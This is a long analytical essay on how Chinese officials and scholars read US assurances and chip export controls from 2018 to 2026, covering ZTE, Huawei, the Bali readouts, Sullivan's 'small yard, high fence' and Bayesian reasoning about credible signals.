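# How Chinese strategists interpret US assurances on technology competition and AI

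## What the US assurances are and how to read Chinese responses

Since 2018, successive US governments have told China that they do not seek to hold back its rise, while increasingly restricting its access to American technology. On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in data centres abroad. Three days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

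This behavior could come from a government that wants stable relations and guards only a few military technologies, or from one that has settled on containment, a policy of holding back a rival's growth in power, and offers friendly words because they require little of it. Chinese texts describe US technology controls as containment (*ezhi*). Chinese officials and scholars have spent eight years working out which government they face, and their answer now bears directly on AI. They already have a view of how far to trust American promises, and they would bring it to any US restraint offer, meaning a proposal by Washington to limit its own AI development, its use of AI or its measures against China's AI.

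### Why a threat needs an assurance

An assurance is a statement or act meant to convince a rival that one will not harm it if it shows restraint. Every threat needs an assurance to work. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, takes this point from Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of deterrence: "stop or I'll shoot" works only with an unspoken promise not to shoot someone who stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Similarly, if Washington threatened further chip restrictions unless China changed some practice, Chinese leaders who expected the restrictions regardless would see only a loss in complying.

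*When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly 2025), the introduction to a book on coercion, describes an "assurance dilemma." The steps a government takes to make its threat believable also make it harder to believe its promise to withhold punishment if the target complies. In the 1990s, for example, Iraqi leaders concluded that the sanctions on their country would continue however much they complied. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them, and he defied the inspectors.

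Such fears can be reasonable. A coercing government often has several demands and may keep up the pressure after only some are met. Other actors that can also impose punishments may not feel bound by the bargain. Both worries fit China's position. The president does not control Congress. Senators have drafted their own chip bills, including one that would let Congress review licences for sales to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

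Even so, an assurance can work without being fully believed. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 although Muammar Qaddafi suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway. In 2011, their air power helped to topple him. An assurance is sincere if its maker intends to keep it even when breaking it would benefit them, and the Libyan government had no way to check that in 2003.

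Pauly's cases involve much weaker states pursuing nuclear weapons, whereas China can retaliate, so his reasoning applies to chips better than any success rate drawn from those cases would. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, says an assurance's credibility depends on power and a reputation for restraint. Washington has had to build that reputation while adding controls.

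### What the controls do

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls on chips. A control can depend on the item (such as a chip above a set performance level), the country of destination, the buyer or the use. The November 2026 rule depends partly on use. It covers advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

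A licence requirement lets officials approve an application, attach conditions or refuse it, and they can announce beforehand that they will presume refusal. Under the same text, they can therefore approve applications routinely one year and block them the next, so judging American intentions requires looking at how officials apply the rule as well as what it says.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of named foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. An American supplier needs a licence to ship a listed company goods that it could otherwise have sold freely, and under some rules so does a foreign supplier whose product depends on American technology. Listing can cut off components and design software that a manufacturer cannot quickly replace, but it does not freeze a company's money or forbid all dealings with it.

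AI developers need advanced chips both to train models and to run them. To train a model, engineers pass huge quantities of data through it and adjust its billions of internal numbers, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The trained model then uses chips for every answer it gives. A shortage therefore limits how large the next model can be and how many people and automated agents can use a model. Chips are easier to control than research papers, which cross borders freely, because customs officers can stop a shipment. Washington bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News reported, but a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a third country instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave that gap as its reason for the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

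### Why words alone persuade so little

Suppose Beijing gives a 20% chance that Washington is restrained and an 80% chance that it is containing China. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If Washington then declares, "We do not contain you," Beijing's estimate stays at 20%, because either kind of government would say this.

Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that the US government is restrained and an 80% chance that it is containing China. Washington then makes a major concession, such as lifting a control that hurts China, which a restrained government would do 60% of the time and a containing one 10%. Out of 100 possible governments, 12 of the 20 restrained ones and 8 of the 80 containing ones would concede. Since 12 of the 20 that concede are restrained, Beijing's estimate rises to 60%. A new control would instead lower the estimate. If restrained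 governments impose one 50% of the time and containing governments 90%, then 10 restrained and 72 containing governments would do so, and the estimate would fall from 20% to about 12%.

The calculation is Bayes's rule. Write *p* for the earlier estimate, *r* for the chance that a restrained government would act as Washington did, and *c* for the chance that a containing one would. The new estimate is

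*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

When *r* equals *c*, as with the verbal denial, they cancel and *p* is left where it was.

If each act is separate evidence, a concession followed by a new control raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, then lowers it to about 45%, still above where it started. The weakest input is *c*, the chance that a containing government would make the same concession. A Chinese analyst may put that chance at one half, because such a government might want to earn money for American firms or keep Chinese firms dependent on them. For that analyst, the concession raises the estimate only from 20% to 23%. Two analysts in Beijing can therefore agree on every fact about an American gesture and still reach estimates of 60% and 23% because they disagree about *c*.

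Credible signals are also scarce. In Yoder's account, a signal is credible only if sending it would hurt a dishonest sender. Leaders who make threats can stake their standing at home on carrying them out, and an honest leader loses nothing by doing so. This works less well for promises of restraint, because voters are more likely to punish concessions than toughness. In experiments, the penalty for breaking an assurance was weaker than the penalty for an empty threat, or absent. The remaining credible signals are mostly concessions that leave even a well-meaning government more exposed. Such a government also hesitates to make them, which is why the example has 60% and not 100%. The recipient must then guess which dispute a gesture is meant to address. A looser chip rule might reflect second thoughts about containing China, or only a wish to settle a tariff dispute.

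Americans have faced the same problem in judging China's intentions. In the early 2000s China gave little sign of wanting to overturn the US-led order, but this revealed little about its intentions, since even a hostile China would have gained by cooperating while it was weak. Yoder thinks a rising state has less need to worry about a declining state's intentions, because it becomes safer over time. Chip controls make this somewhat less reassuring for China, because they can slow its rise.

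### Whose voice counts in Beijing

People in China who speak about US policy differ greatly in authority. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, says in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* (Swaine 2021) applies this principle to sort sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative, and *Occidental Fall* (Czin and Matthias 2026) keeps the same scale. Swaine does not mention China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which responds to US controls and issues China's own, but by Miller's rule its statements belong in the same category as the foreign ministry's.

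| Rank | Who speaks | What a reader can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top leaders, in speeches and readouts (a readout is a government's published summary of a meeting or call) | The line that everyone below has to follow | Leaves out whatever the leadership prefers not to air |
| 2 | Foreign ministry and MOFCOM | The official answer to a particular US measure | Stock phrases, with little sign of private belief |
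| 3 | Party newspapers, above all *People's Daily* | Which grievances the leadership wants repeated | Weight varies greatly with the type of article |
| 4 | State-linked institutes: China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | The reasoning of analysts with channels to officials | Hard to tell advice from defence of existing policy |
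| 5 | University centres: Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) | Specialist proposals and the range of permitted argument | No power to commit the government |

An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the views of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The authority of articles under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the centre", is less clear. Swaine has at different times called them quasi-authoritative and a prominent non-authoritative source. The *Global Times* is a commercial paper and its editorials are not authoritative, although foreign journalists have often mistaken its views for the government's. In 2016, for example, *The Guardian* based a headline about seizing Taiwan by force on a *Global Times* editorial.

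Swaine's scale classes a scholar's signed article as non-authoritative, whether the scholar works at CICIR or at a university. Ranking the institutes higher rests on a judgement that their researchers have better access to policymakers. CICIR is under the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service, and CSIS, a Washington research centre that translates Chinese texts, credits it with "significant influence" on the leadership's foreign-policy thinking. CIIS has a similar tie to the foreign ministry. But personal networks matter as well as institutional channels, according to *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), so a well-connected professor may have more influence than a researcher at a more prestigious institute.

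Scholars at both kinds of institution work under what the same paper calls "guided autonomy". *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, from the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, warns foreigners that their Chinese counterparts come with a political mission and official talking points. In a rough test of this, Wuthnow and Ji (2023) read 47 articles by senior Chinese strategists on US policy in Asia. The strategists mostly avoided bold proposals and often repeated current policy, though they disagreed about whether China should compete harder or steady the relationship. Scholarly writing therefore shows fairly well what people may argue in China, but it is a poor guide to what the leadership will decide.

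Much of the argument never becomes public. Miller, in *Valedictory*, distinguishes internal publications with restricted circulation, where officials and experts air competing views before a decision, from public media, which give the party's line afterwards. Internal statements can take a long time to become public. Czin and Matthias point out that Xi contrasted a rising East with a declining West in a 2023 speech to new Central Committee members, but the party journal *Qiushi* published the speech only in January 2025. Until then, a search of the public record would have missed the clearest statement of the leadership's view.

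Censorship also shapes the tone of Chinese coverage. A week before Trump's first inauguration in 2017, a leaked order reportedly told Chinese outlets to use only copy from Xinhua, the state news agency, on relations with the United States, and barred unauthorised criticism of Trump. The China Project cautions that such leaks are hard to authenticate, but the example is still a reason not to treat muted coverage as evidence that the government trusts the United States. The Shenzhen readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), needs the same caution. In it, Xi asks for "concrete action" on what the leaders had agreed, but the readout doesn't mention the new chip rule. We can infer that Beijing wanted a warm public record, but not whether Xi raised chips in the meeting.

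Foreign readers also see a selective sample, because ministries choose what to issue in English and outsiders tend to translate the most striking statements. Swaine criticized the American scholar Rush Doshi for relying on one outspoken professor, Jin Canrong, as evidence of what the leadership thinks about US decline, when other Chinese specialists disagreed. Chinese editors select similarly. For example, *People's Daily* regularly quotes the economist Jeffrey Sachs on the futility of American hegemony.

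Chinese accusations of containment are hard to interpret for the same reason as American denials of it. Officials who believe the accusation would make it, but so would officials who only find it useful in a negotiation or at home. Czin and Matthias similarly think Chinese officials find talk of American decline both true and convenient. Beijing's willingness to lose trade or spend money replacing American chips is better evidence of what it believes.

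## Company blacklists, chip controls and a promise not to contain China, 2018 to 2022

China's effort to replace American chips became far more urgent in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American firms for seven years from selling parts and software to ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* treats the ZTE ban, rather than the much broader chip controls of October 2022, as the decisive moment for Chinese leaders. Chinese leaders had already spent years preparing for containment by the time Joe Biden told Xi that the United States did not seek it.

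### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty and paid $1.2 billion in 2017, then admitted to breaking the settlement and making false statements to US officials. Washington presented the ban as punishment for a repeat offender. ZTE could not replace many of the American chips because international telecommunications standards specified them. Production stopped, and within months a profitable company was close to bankruptcy. Xi personally asked Trump to intervene, and the Commerce Department lifted the ban after ZTE paid a further fine of $1 billion.

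An American official could cite the reversal as a concession that a government bent on containment would not have made. But by rescuing the company as a favour to Xi, Trump had also shown that its survival depended on him. That November, Tan Tieniu, a senior figure at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the standing committee of China's legislature that the ban had been a disaster, and that China would have to stop relying on imported core components to avoid another.

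Chinese behaviour changed along with the speeches. In July 2018 a science ministry newspaper began listing "chokepoint" technologies that China could get only from the United States and its allies. It named 35, seven of them in semiconductors. Chinese companies stockpiled chips far beyond their current needs, and in 2019 the central government added $35 billion to a national chip fund that it had started in 2014 with $21 billion. The extra money may not have been a response to the ban, since Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for economic reasons well before then. Better evidence of a response is that, according to CSIS, officials moved support away from the most profitable products and towards the parts that Washington could cut off.

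The Commerce Department next put Huawei, a larger company, and dozens of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. It called Huawei a national security risk and cited criminal charges that the company had broken US sanctions on Iran. Within days, Trump made that rationale less clear by saying he might include Huawei in a trade deal.

The listing also left a gap, because Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid foreign factories, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. In May 2020 the department began to require licences for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American software or equipment. In August it extended the requirement to chips designed by other companies. US officials said Huawei had been working around the listing. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. The two rules let Washington control chips made by foreign companies, and it used a similar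 method against other Chinese organisations in 2022.

Chinese officials explained the campaign as an attempt to remove a competitor. In *The Right Way for China and the United States to Get Along*, a speech he gave in New York as foreign minister, Wang (2022) called Huawei a wholly private company. He said Washington had used government resources to suppress it around the world, but he did not mention the criminal charges.

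### How containment became the accepted explanation

The belief that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese technology was already common before Huawei's listing. In *Seizing Core Technologies*, Segal (2019), an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, reviewed what Chinese officials, academics and executives had said about US technology policy. He found a "widespread consensus" that its purpose was to slow China's rise as a science and technology power. His evidence predates the listing, since he described Huawei stockpiling parts in case of a ban on US sales. He worked from published statements and not a poll, so he could not measure how many people held this view, and he would have missed those who doubted it privately.

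Li Zheng, of the Ministry of State Security's institute CICIR, wrote that Americans saw technology as the "last barrier" against China's challenge. Zhou Xiaoming, a former diplomat, expected containment to become normal and to intensify. Most of the analysts Segal read thought that American policy came from declining US power and panic about Chinese advances in fields such as AI, not from China's industrial subsidies or theft of trade secrets. If they were right, there would be little room for bargaining, because China could satisfy Washington only by slowing its own progress, not by changing its subsidies or punishing theft.

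In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not hack companies for commercial advantage, but by 2018 American officials and security firms were reporting that Chinese hackers had returned. Segal thought Chinese leaders might see little to gain from honouring the agreement if they believed that the United States was containing them anyway. He also suggested that Beijing might have only wanted a pause while it reorganised its hackers to get caught less often.

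Chinese specialists took longer to agree on US strategy as a whole. Wuthnow and Ji compared 31 articles by senior strategists from the Trump years with 16 written after Biden took office, sorting each by the motive it gave for American policy in Asia. Under Trump, some strategists saw classic containment, while others thought the president mainly wanted better trade deals and more money from allies. Those writing under Biden agreed that the motive was containment. They called his approach an "upgrade" because he worked with allies and used more economic tools, including export controls. Zhang Weiwei of CIIS, the foreign ministry's institute, counted the growing Entity List among the means of "weakening China while strengthening America".

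The study covers regional strategy, not just technology, so it doesn't contradict Segal. Chinese analysts seem to have decided first that containment was the motive for US technology policy, and later that it was the motive for the rest of US policy. However, the samples are small: the share of articles linking Taiwan to the American strategy rose from 23% to 44%, but each percentage represents only about seven articles.

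Biden's steadier methods probably strengthened the suspicion. While Trump treated Huawei as a bargaining chip, a Chinese analyst could explain a control as a negotiating move that Washington would drop in return for concessions. Biden kept most of Trump's restrictions, added others and did not offer to lift them as part of a deal. Qin and Jiang (2023), in *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争* (on the Biden administration's "techno-geopolitical competition" with China), report that the Entity List held 639 Chinese companies by March 2023, including more than 155 added under Biden.

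### Biden's assurances and the two Bali readouts

Chinese officials first published a set of assurances from Biden after a video summit in November 2021. In their account, he told Xi that the United States did not seek to change China's system, was not reviving its alliances against China, did not support Taiwan independence and had no intention of conflict. Xi also asked him to act on his word that he was not seeking a new Cold War. The White House's account, *Virtual Summit between Xi Jinping and Joseph Biden* (2021), includes Biden's reaffirmation of the US "one China" policy and his call for "common-sense guardrails" on competition, but none of the assurances that the Chinese side listed.

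Chinese diplomats soon numbered Biden's assurances, calling them the "four noes and one no-intention" and later the "five noes". They often used numbers this way. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the vice foreign minister Xie Feng summed up the whole summit as "3, 4, 2 and 1", starting with Xi's three principles and four priority areas. Numbering the assurances turned remarks from several conversations into a fixed list, and Chinese officials could then accuse Washington of breaking items on it. Wang did this in his New York speech in September 2022, when he recited the assurances, said that people hoped to see them "translated into real actions", and complained that the American team seemed to be playing from two musical scores.

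US officials neither disowned the list nor adopted it. After the 2021 summit, a journalist asked a senior American official whether Biden had really said that he did not support Taiwan independence. The official replied only that the United States had often taken that position, according to *Rapid roundup of the Xi-Biden video summit* in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy. In 2023 Xinhua reported that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had promised in Beijing to abide by Biden's commitments. When VOA asked the State Department for confirmation for its article *Did Biden Make a Series of Promises to Xi?*, the department pointed to Blinken's public remarks, which did not mention any promises. The exiled dissident Wei Jingsheng told VOA that a promise, unlike a statement, implies an obligation between two parties.

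Biden and Xi met in person in Bali on November 14, 2022, and the gap between the two governments' accounts widened. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022).

| Subject | Biden in the US readout | Biden in the Chinese readout |
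|---|---|---|
| Competition | Will "compete vigorously", but competition should not become conflict | No intention of conflict and no new Cold War |
| Allies | Will align efforts with them as part of competing | Does not seek to revitalise alliances against China |
| China's political system | No assurance; raises human rights | Respects it and does not seek to change it |
| Taiwan | "One China" policy unchanged; opposes unilateral changes by either side | Does not support independence or seek to use Taiwan to contain China |
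| Decoupling | Nothing | No intention to seek it |
| China's economic development | Nothing | No intention to halt it |
| Containment | Nothing | No intention to contain China |

The last three assurances, which matter most for technology, were additions to the earlier list. Only the Chinese government published them, but it may not have invented them. The White House also left out the assurance about China's political system, although Blinken had publicly said in a speech that May, according to VOA, that the United States did not seek to transform it. In the same speech, he said Washington did not seek to stop China's economy from growing. American officials may have left the assurances out because they preferred to show voters a president competing with China and complaining about it.

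Biden left Beijing to announce the new promises, which made them weaker because he staked less of his standing at home on them. In the Chinese readout, Xi asked the United States to stop "talking in one way and acting in another". Neither government mentioned in its readout that Washington had imposed its broadest chip controls on China five weeks earlier.

### Sullivan's speech and the October controls

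Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described American aims differently at a technology conference on September 16, 2022. He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", letting competitors advance as long as it stayed a couple of generations ahead. For basic technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

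Sullivan said sanctions had forced the Russians to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could both prevent sales and serve as a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and, over time, weakening their forces. He did not name China in that passage, but few listeners would have doubted that it was the competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". He also called leadership in biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative, although his remarks about the largest possible lead concerned technologies such as chips.

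Three weeks later, on October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the controls. They worked at several points in the supply chain, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out:

- **Chips and supercomputers.** Exporters needed licences to send China the most powerful computing chips, computers containing them, or anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the requirement reached more goods made outside the United States.
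- **Chip factories.** Exporters needed licences to supply any Chinese factory making chips beyond set limits: processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers are more advanced), working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. Officials would presume refusal for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case.
- **Tools and people.** Makers of chip-making machines faced new limits on what they could sell, and Americans could no longer help such factories develop or produce advanced chips without a licence.

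CSIS identified three breaks with the previous 25 years of US policy. First, Washington now restricted chips for the whole of China, after mostly restricting them by military use or named buyer. Second, it was setting leading Chinese firms back from a level they had already reached, where earlier policy had tried to slow China's progress. Third, Biden's officials meant to keep the new performance limits fixed instead of raising them every few years as technology improved, so that the gap would widen as the rest of the world advanced. The third change is close to what Sullivan had described.

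### Why Chinese analysts believed Sullivan

There is only indirect evidence that Chinese analysts took Sullivan's speech as the truer statement of American intent. Wang spoke in New York six days after Sullivan but did not name him, and Chinese scholars more often argued from the controls themselves. But they attributed to Washington the aim that Sullivan announced and Biden denied. Qin and Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that the United States was blocking China at the high end of industry and moving low-end production to other countries, so that China could not compete with it now or later. In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, two Chinese economists described the controls as a way to stop technology spreading and to raise the cost of innovation in China. But they saw a change from Trump's leaning towards "full decoupling" to Biden's "small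 yard, high fence", his administration's name for strict controls on a few technologies.

Sullivan's words carried weight partly because action followed so quickly. Washington gives up little by making a tough speech to Americans or a friendly remark to Xi, but the controls meant lost sales for Nvidia and AMD, which could no longer sell their best AI chips in a large market. Two days before Sullivan spoke, when Washington's plans first leaked, *China Daily* published *US' planned curbs on chip exports seen as tech hegemony* (Ma and Wang, 2022), which quoted officials and experts who said that the curbs would hurt American chip companies too. Sullivan therefore confirmed a view that already existed in China.

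American commentators drew the same connection. Schneider and Zhang (2022), in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, interviewed a former US export-control official who called the speech transformational. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described the new policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". Chinese scholars could therefore use American sources to argue that the US was containing China. An institute at Peking University later did so with *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, a Chinese translation of another American study of the controls, by Harithas and Schumacher. The translation begins with Sullivan's line about the lead, and in the introduction the Chinese editor says the controls are meant to throttle China's progress in AI.

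Chinese readers could also see that Sullivan had changed his mind. In April 2021 Tsinghua University's security centre (CISS) published a digest of his views, *美国总统国家安全事务助理沙利文对华观点总结(二)* (2021). It quotes a 2019 article in which he and Kurt Campbell argued that technology limits should be selective and that going too far could push other countries towards China. Readers who had expected Biden to govern as that article advised had reason by October 2022 to trust moderate American statements less.

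More fundamentally, Biden's assurances could work only if some form of Chinese restraint would satisfy Washington, and Sullivan's speech did not describe any. A country that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to tighten its controls, whatever its rival does. Sullivan may not have meant that goal so literally, but he set no upper limit that a Chinese official could cite.

Beijing's first response to the controls was mild. It criticised them, brought a case at the World Trade Organization and did little else publicly for some months. CSIS thinks the timing and breadth of the rules surprised Chinese leaders, but that they had expected something similar since ZTE and were already carrying out most of their response. American officials had also acted on low expectations of the other side. They reasoned that China would pursue independence in chips whatever Washington did, so restraint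 would gain nothing and the United States might as well try to make the effort fail.

### The American reply

US officials said the target was the Chinese military. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning, run autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who led the bureau, said his "north star" was keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

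On the day of the Bali meeting, Axelrod (2022), the official in charge of enforcing the controls, made the same argument in *在国际事务学会2022年秋季高级会议上的讲话*, a speech that a Chinese website translated in full. He recalled that in the 1930s, before the Second World War, the United States had let an American inventor sell hundreds of flight simulators to Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union, and he argued that a machine with no weapon in it can still help an enemy fight. The same is true of an AI chip, which can run a shopping site or a missile simulation.

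A rule that names only military buyers fails if a civilian company can pass the chips on, which is a serious reason for covering a whole country. American inspectors could not always find out who had the chips. The bureau complained that host governments delayed its checks on buyers, and it announced with the controls that firms it could not inspect might be added to the Entity List. Even the harsher treatment of Chinese-owned factories is consistent with this concern about military use, since their owners answer to Beijing, but it is equally consistent with containment, as is most of the rule. To judge motive from the text, readers would have to know how much American officials regretted the damage to Chinese civilian industry, and Sullivan had given Chinese readers little reason to think they did.

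Part of the disagreement is about what "containment" means. Americans tend to associate it with the Cold War, when the United States traded very little with the Soviet Union. By Wang's figures, trade between the United States and China passed $750 billion in 2021, up 28.7% in a year. With that much trade, a White House official could sincerely deny containing China while withholding the best chips from it. Qin and Jiang start from the premise that technology has become the main source of a state's power, so for them, chip controls are a form of containment. By that definition, Biden was already breaking the promise when he made it in Bali.

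## "Small yard, high fence" and the first AI talks, 2023 to January 2025

On March 6, 2023, less than four months after the Bali meeting, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Yu (2024), in the Chatham House study *China 'under siege'*, counts this as the first time he openly named the United States as leading an effort to contain China. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, noted that he generally avoided criticising Washington directly in public. Chinese diplomats had made similar accusations before, but once Xi made this one himself, every official below him had to follow it.

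Xi was speaking to political advisers from private business, after a year in which the economy had grown by only 3%. In China Daily's bilingual report of the meeting, he makes the accusation just before mentioning two other difficulties, the pandemic and a slowing economy. He then praised China for growing 5.2% a year over five years despite these difficulties, and asked private companies to help make the country self-reliant in technology. China Daily left the accusation out of the English summary on the same page. Xi therefore seems to have been talking mainly to his own country, where it helped him to blame Washington for part of the slowdown, though he may also have believed the accusation.

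The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, addressed "guardrails", Biden's word for arrangements to stop competition becoming conflict. The Rockbridge Report (2023) quoted him as saying that if the United States did not brake, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". Qin was objecting to the very competition that Washington was offering to manage safely.

### The American answer

Two senior US officials tried to answer such charges in April. On April 20, Yellen said in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* that US security measures were not designed to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization" or to win a commercial advantage. She called a full separation of the two economies "disastrous for both countries". She said the measures would be narrow and that Washington would keep them even where they hurt American economic interests. Accepting those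 losses was meant to show that the motive was security and not profit, but a government set on containing China would accept them too.

A week later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) said that the United States was protecting its most important technologies with "a small yard and high fence". He said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries that wanted to challenge the United States militarily, and were not the "technology blockade" that Beijing alleged. He also noted that US-China trade had just set a record. He borrowed a phrase from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who had said that Europe was for "de-risking", not decoupling. De-risking means reducing dependence on China in sensitive sectors, and Western governments presented it as milder than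 decoupling.

China Daily's Chinese-language explainer traces the yard metaphor to Samm Sacks, an analyst at the American think tank New America, who proposed it in 2018. Under that proposal, Washington would guard a few technologies inside the yard more strictly than before and could open up to China again outside it. Sullivan kept the stricter protection, but on openness he promised only that the United States was "not cutting off trade".

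Even so, this was a better assurance than the ones in Bali, because outsiders could check it. They can count the technologies, companies and countries that a rule covers, but they cannot observe whether Biden "intends" to contain China. The drawback for Washington was that each new rule would count against the promise. Neither speaker published a list of what belonged in the yard, or described anything China could do to get a technology taken out of it. Yellen also said that the tools must be "readily adaptable when circumstances change", which left room to add more. Sullivan neither repeated nor withdrew his September 2022 statement that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible, a goal that could justify controls on technologies that would not tilt the military balance.

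### Why Chinese critics rejected the metaphor

Yellen mentioned in her speech that Washington was considering limits on American investment in some Chinese technologies. The next day, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about an order Biden was preparing on chips, quantum computing and AI. The spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, replied that the Americans had been building "small yards with high fences" and that their "true intention" was to take away China's right to development and preserve US supremacy (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on April 21, 2023*, 2023). Biden signed the order in August.

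Yan Xuetong, a professor at Tsinghua University and one of China's best-known strategists, accepted more of Sullivan's description than Wang did. In an interview that July, he said Washington was not trying to decouple the two economies, which was why it could restrict Chinese technology while still doing billions of dollars of trade. He thought it wanted to hold back China's high technology, partly by disrupting research cooperation between China and other countries. In China Daily's Chinese-language account of the interview, he also said that Americans who speak of a "prosperous" China mean its living standards, not its national power. He said they had long hoped China would become "a second Japan".

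Yan and Sullivan therefore agreed about much of what the controls did but disagreed about whether a narrow control can be containment. Yan, like Qin and Jiang, thought it could. A smaller yard would not reassure someone who holds this view, and Yan said that China would invest more in high technology whatever the yard's size.

The newspaper's English version made Yan sound harsher. *Efforts to isolate China put technology leaps at risk, academic says* (Ke, Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023) attributes to him the view that Biden sought to shut China out by "decoupling and severing supply chains". His recorded remarks in the Chinese account are a safer guide to his argument, and they are about technology and don't address most trade.

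"De-risking" met similar suspicion. In a Washington Post report on Yellen's visit to Beijing in July 2023, Shen Yamei, who directed American studies at CIIS, the foreign ministry's institute, said the American version was really "de-Sinification", which "means excluding China". Sullivan would have pointed to the record trade figures. Shen's claim is more plausible for the sectors that Western governments called sensitive, where reducing dependence on China does mean buying less from Chinese companies.

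According to a CSIS summary of his article, Jian Junbo, a specialist on Europe at Fudan University, argued that European policy had not really changed and that the softer term "de-risking" might be more dangerous for China than "decoupling". Few European governments would have supported decoupling, but almost anyone can agree to reduce a risk, even if they disagree about what the risk is. The term could therefore help Washington bring Europe into its controls. On this view, a more moderate American tone is itself a threat, so it is hard to see what wording could have reassured Jian.

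Other Chinese analysts saw de-risking as an admission of weakness. The American political scientist Michael Beckley's article "Delusions of Détente" was circulating among Chinese specialists in September or October 2023. It argued that containing China would serve the United States better than engaging it, and would be less likely to end in war. Three Chinese scholars responded in US-China Perception Monitor's *Chinese Experts on 'Delusions of Détente'*. One of them, Diao Daming of Renmin University, wrote that the change from "decoupling" to "de-risking" showed that the United States could not cut its ties with China completely. By this reasoning, Washington moderated its language because it had to, so the new wording is a poor guide to what it would do if it became less dependent.

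The other two replies are surprising after Xi's speech, because both scholars wrote as though containment could still be avoided. Shao Yuqun, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, warned that China would become a real enemy "if" the United States adopted containment. Wei Zongyou of Fudan University described a more confrontational American policy since Trump, but noted that Washington had not officially declared it to be containment. Both were writing in English for Americans, and arguing against containment only makes sense if readers still have a choice. Their articles are therefore weak evidence that they privately disagreed with Xi.

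Shao also explained why American officials' assurance that they do not want a new Cold War might fail. The officials are thinking mostly of their own country's rivalry with the Soviet Union, but Chinese strategists, she wrote, connect the Cold War more with Asia and so may not grasp what the Americans mean.

Beckley replied that the two countries understood each other clearly and that the problem was their opposed interests. He cited a 1998 internal speech in which Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, called the United States an enemy even though relations were friendly at the time. He also described a "credible commitment problem", in which any concession large enough to reassure one country would leave the other dangerously exposed. This is close to Yoder's point about costly signals, and it applies to chips. Washington could have shown restraint by selling its best AI processors to China,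 but it could not have taken them back if China then used them for weapons.

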